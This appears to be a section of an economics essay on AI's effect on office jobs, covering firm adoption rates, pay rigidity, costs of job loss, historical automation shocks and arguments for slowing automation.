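
Workers also need time to learn to use AI. People who have used it for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks than newer users do, while age, education and sex explain little of the difference in use. Market analysts are further along than most workers. About 61 per cent of workers who prepare research reports use AI for that task, as do 58 per cent of those who analyse data for trends. Across the whole economy, fewer than 3 per cent of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the workers who perform them.

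Saving workers' time also doesn't automatically reduce a firm's wage bill. If ten analysts at an agency each save 10 per cent of their week, they free up the equivalent of one full-time job, but the agency can't cut that job until it redistributes the work. It may prefer to let the analysts take on more clients or go home on time.

Firms have so far adopted AI about as fast as they planned to. In early 2025, around 9 per cent told the Census Bureau that they expected to use it within six months, and about that many did by the end of June, according to a research note from the Federal Reserve (2026). For the first half of 2026, the expected share was a little over 20 per cent, and the actual share at the end of June was 21.7 per cent. Faster progress at AI laboratories evidently didn't change firms' plans. But these figures cover only whether a firm uses AI at all, so they wouldn't show a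 firm going from drafting emails with AI to replacing a department with it.

Delays in adoption can also widen the gap between what models can do and what firms use them for, so adoption could later speed up without any further progress in AI. Jaimovich and Siu, in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), found that since the mid-1980s the United States had lost its routine jobs mostly in and around recessions. An ordinary downturn in the late 2020s could therefore bring several years of postponed automation at once.

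### What employers do before they cut pay

Employers rarely cut the salary of someone who stays. Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz studied ADP's payroll records for 2008 to 2016 in *Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments* (2019). In an average year, 2.4 per cent of people who stayed with their employer took a cut in base pay, and about a third had no change. Among those on a salary, 3.6 per cent took a cut.

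Elsby and Solon's *How Prevalent is Downward Rigidity in Nominal Wages?* reviews other studies of payroll records and pay slips and reports a very different figure, with 15 to 25 per cent of stayers taking a pay cut in a typical year of low inflation. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what counts as pay, because when Grigsby and colleagues include bonuses, the share taking a cut rises to 16 per cent. Bonuses make up about a tenth of yearly earnings for people near the top of the pay scale and almost nothing for the lowest-paid 40 per cent. A senior analyst can therefore lose income while keeping the same salary, though bonuses in the ADP records hardly varied with the business cycle.

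A three-year pay freeze would reduce the purchasing power of a salary by about 10 per cent if inflation stayed at 3.7 per cent, the rate in the year to November 2026, and by less than 6 per cent if inflation were 2 per cent.

People who change jobs are less protected from pay cuts, and 38 per cent of them moved to lower base pay. Yet Grigsby and colleagues found that over the business cycle, recruits' pay moved almost exactly in line with that of similar people already at the firm. This is consistent with the flat salaries of young workers in ADP's recent records, but harder to reconcile with the fall in starting pay that Azar and colleagues report for exposed occupations. The findings could both be true, because a recession affects a whole firm for a year or two, whereas AI may permanently change what a particular junior job is worth, and an employer can then advertise that job at a lower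 grade.

If employers can't cut the salaries of existing staff, and paying new hires less would cause resentment, their one easy option is to hire fewer people. An early AI shock should therefore show up first as fewer vacancies and then as smaller raises. Layoffs and open pay cuts would follow only if these weren't enough.

Employers cut pay faster in an emergency. During the 2007–2009 recession, the share of workers taking a pay cut rose to 6.6 per cent among salaried staff who stayed with their employer. *Nominal Wage Adjustments during the Pandemic Recession* (Grigsby, Hurst and colleagues, 2021) shows that the pandemic produced as many cuts in three months as that entire recession had. Most of the pandemic cuts fell on high earners and didn't last long. They were concentrated in firms that were also shedding many staff, so they added to the harm from job losses and did little to prevent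 them.

### When departures are enough

Suppose an occupation has 100 analysts and 4 leave each year to retire or do something else (an invented rate). Demand for their work then drops within a year. For the last column, suppose also that employers buy 1 per cent more hours for each 1 per cent fall in pay.

| Fall in hours needed | Analysts needed | Analysts left after departures | Result at the old pay | Years without hiring that would absorb the fall | Pay cut that would avoid layoffs |
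|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97 | 96 | 1 recruit | 0.7 | None |
| 10% | 90 | 96 | 6 too many | 2.6 | 6% |
| 25% | 75 | 96 | 21 too many | 7.0 | 22% |

In the first row, graduate hiring falls from four people to one, but nobody loses a job, unemployment among experienced analysts stays at zero, and average pay barely moves. Late 2026 looked much like this, with few layoffs and weak hiring of beginners in jobs exposed to AI.

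In the other rows, the outcome depends on how fast the fall happens. A 25 per cent fall over seven years would require a long hiring freeze but no layoffs. The same fall over two years would leave about 17 surplus analysts. Pay cuts could keep them in work, but if employers bought only half a per cent more hours for each 1 per cent cut in pay, pay in the last row would have to fall by 39 per cent.

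A single agency can shrink faster without dismissing anyone than the whole occupation can. About 16 per cent of workers in the industries Azar and colleagues studied left their employer each year, but most took similar jobs elsewhere. If every agency stops recruiting, those workers will have no similar jobs to move to, and each agency will lose fewer people than it expected. If the number leaving the occupation fell from four to three, even the 3 per cent case would leave no openings for beginners.

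Actual falls in demand have mostly been smaller than in any of these rows. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years, or about 0.2 per cent a year. Employees expect it to rise by 0.5 per cent. The Burning Glass Institute's narrow count of white-collar jobs has fallen by about 0.6 per cent a year since April 2023. Computer programmers are an exception. Their number fell by 17 per cent in two years, close to the pace in the second row, though some may have become software developers, which the statistics count as a separate occupation.

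### What losing a job costs

When departures don't reduce staff enough, the workers whom firms lay off can lose far more than a few months' pay. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years at one firm and left during mass layoffs in the 1980s. Their earnings began to fall about three years before they left. Five or six years afterwards, they still earned about 25 per cent less than they would have if they had kept their jobs.

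Laid-off workers lose more earnings when unemployment is high. Davis and von Wachter, in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), added up the earnings that men with at least three years at larger US firms lost over the twenty years after a mass layoff, giving less weight to later years. The losses equalled 1.4 years of former earnings for men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6 per cent, and 2.8 years when it was above 8 per cent. For an analyst earning $80,000, that would be $112,000 or $224,000.

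The smaller figure may be too low for workers displaced by AI, even with US unemployment at 4 per cent in November 2026, because someone whose whole occupation is shrinking can face a bad job market in a healthy economy. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (Huckfeldt, 2022) finds that lasting earnings losses fall mainly on people who have to take work in a less skilled occupation. AI would make such moves more common.

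Beginners who can't get hired also lose earnings, though less permanently. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) studied Canadian men who left college during recessions. Their earnings started about 9 per cent lower, and the gap took roughly ten years to close. They caught up by moving to better employers as the economy recovered. If AI has removed the better jobs, graduates can't catch up this way.

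### Three earlier shocks

Telephone operation is the closest precedent for a machine taking over an office job. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that automated at different times and finds that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city automated.

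Girls who grew up in those cities found work as often as girls elsewhere, because clerical and service jobs were growing. But women already working the switchboards were more likely to have a lower-paying occupation or no job ten years later. A city's labour market could therefore look fully recovered while displaced operators were still worse off.

Like the automatic telephone switch, AI automates the central tasks of an entry-level job. But operators made up only about 2 per cent of employed young women, and AT&T converted one city at a time, replacing its last manual exchange only in 1978. The switch also left other office work, such as typing, for the next generation of young women to move into, and AI now threatens that work too.

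Chinese imports affected more people in a shorter period. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson attribute to these imports about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) estimate that the imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011, including jobs at suppliers and nearby businesses. The loss averaged about 200,000 jobs a year, which was small relative to national employment but disastrous for furniture-making towns.

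Few people left the places most exposed to Chinese import competition. Factory wages there did not fall noticeably either, perhaps because the less productive workers lost their jobs first. Pay fell outside manufacturing instead, as would be expected if displaced factory workers crowded into other jobs. Import competition stopped growing around 2010, but the damage was still visible in 2019. *Places versus People* (2025), a later study by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and others, finds that total employment in the exposed areas recovered, mainly because young adults and immigrants took jobs in services. Few of the people who took those jobs were former factory workers.

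Office workers have some advantages over the factory workers who faced competition from Chinese imports. They have more education, and their jobs are spread over more cities, so an AI shock should hurt particular places less. But AI may keep improving for longer than the ten years that Chinese imports kept growing.

Adjustment took longest during the British Industrial Revolution. According to Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009), output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent, or about 0.2 per cent a year. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker grew by 90 per cent and wages by 123 per cent.

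Allen's explanation resembles Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment. New machines made capital more valuable, so profits soared. Investment came out of those profits because workers had little to save, and capital took decades to become plentiful enough for wages to catch up. The economic historian Gregory Clark, whose wage series rises sooner and faster, disputes the numbers. War and a population that roughly doubled also held wages down.

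Firms can raise capital far more quickly now, as the data-centre boom shows, so a pause in wage growth caused by a shortage of capital should be much shorter this time. But more mills meant more jobs in 1840 because the machines needed people to tend them, whereas more data centres mean more jobs only while there are tasks that AI can't do. Britain's experience still refutes the idea that wages must follow productivity within a working life, since a weaver who started at fifteen in 1790 would have been sixty-five when wages began to catch up.

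### How fast new work appears

In each of these cases, recovery came from jobs that were new or had been rare. Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller measured that process in *New Frontiers* (2024), using the lists of job titles that the Census Bureau updates every decade. They found that about 60 per cent of US workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had appeared since 1940.

If that change was spread evenly over 78 years, new work replaced a little over 1 per cent of the remaining old work each year. At that rate, replacing a quarter of it would take about 24 years. New work could appear faster than this. Past automation was slow, so the economy rarely had to create work faster, and a large supply of unemployed analysts might lead firms to find uses for them sooner. New jobs also appear in the Census lists only after enough people are doing them.

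According to the same paper, new work appeared where inventions made an occupation's output more useful or where demand for that output grew. It appeared more slowly where inventions automated an occupation's tasks, so people in the most exposed jobs are likely to find new work in a different occupation. Since 1980, most new work has been in well-paid professions, which take years to enter, and in poorly paid services, which take less time.

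Automation's negative effect on demand for labour has also grown over the last four decades, while the positive effect of inventions that help workers has not. These results end in 2018, so they provide little evidence about AI that writes reports. But they give no reason to assume that new tasks will automatically appear faster when automation speeds up.

### Automation can be too fast even when it pays

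Even if displaced workers eventually find new work, Beraja and Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* (2022) that firms give too little weight to the years in between. They base this on the facts that displaced workers take time to move into other occupations and can borrow little while they do so. Their argument does not require a slump or lost sales.

In a hypothetical example, automation costs an analyst $10,000 this year, while she retrains, and leaves her $11,000 better off next year. If she could borrow $10,000 at 5 per cent interest, she would repay $10,500 next year and end up $500 ahead. But banks are reluctant to lend to someone without a salary. If she has used up her savings and has to miss rent payments, even $14,000 next year might not make up for what she loses now.

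A firm deciding whether to automate weighs today's costs against future profits, which it discounts at the market rate of 5 per cent. That rate reflects the patience of people who can save and borrow. The analyst would apply a rate of 40 per cent or more. Because firms ignore that higher rate, they automate sooner than is best for society as a whole. Beraja and Zorzi find that a government would want to slow automation even if it didn't care about inequality. When they fit their model to data, the best pace is considerably slower than the one firms choose, and slowing automation helps even when social insurance is generous.

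Unlike the tax Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose, a tax based on this argument could be temporary, because the case for it weakens as people settle into new occupations. Lending to displaced workers or insuring their wages would deal with the problem more directly, without delaying cheaper services.

The argument applies more to a junior analyst with student debt than to a manager with a paid-off house, and the pay losses found so far fall mostly on people like the analyst. The argument is weaker for workers whose earnings don't recover, as happened to many of the displaced operators and factory workers, because a loan is little use to them.

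The effect of slowing AI adoption depends on how fast firms are adopting it. In the FRED Blog figures, the share of work hours that AI saves has grown by about a third of a percentage point a year. Even if employers had cut their workforces to match, ordinary departures of 4 per cent a year would have been about twelve times the reduction required. This average hides larger savings in occupations such as programming and leaves out work that agents do on their own. Still, the annual increase would have to be more than ten times as large before departures and a hiring freeze were no longer enough to avoid layoffs in the typical occupation. METR's measure of AI capability has been rising roughly tenfold a year.
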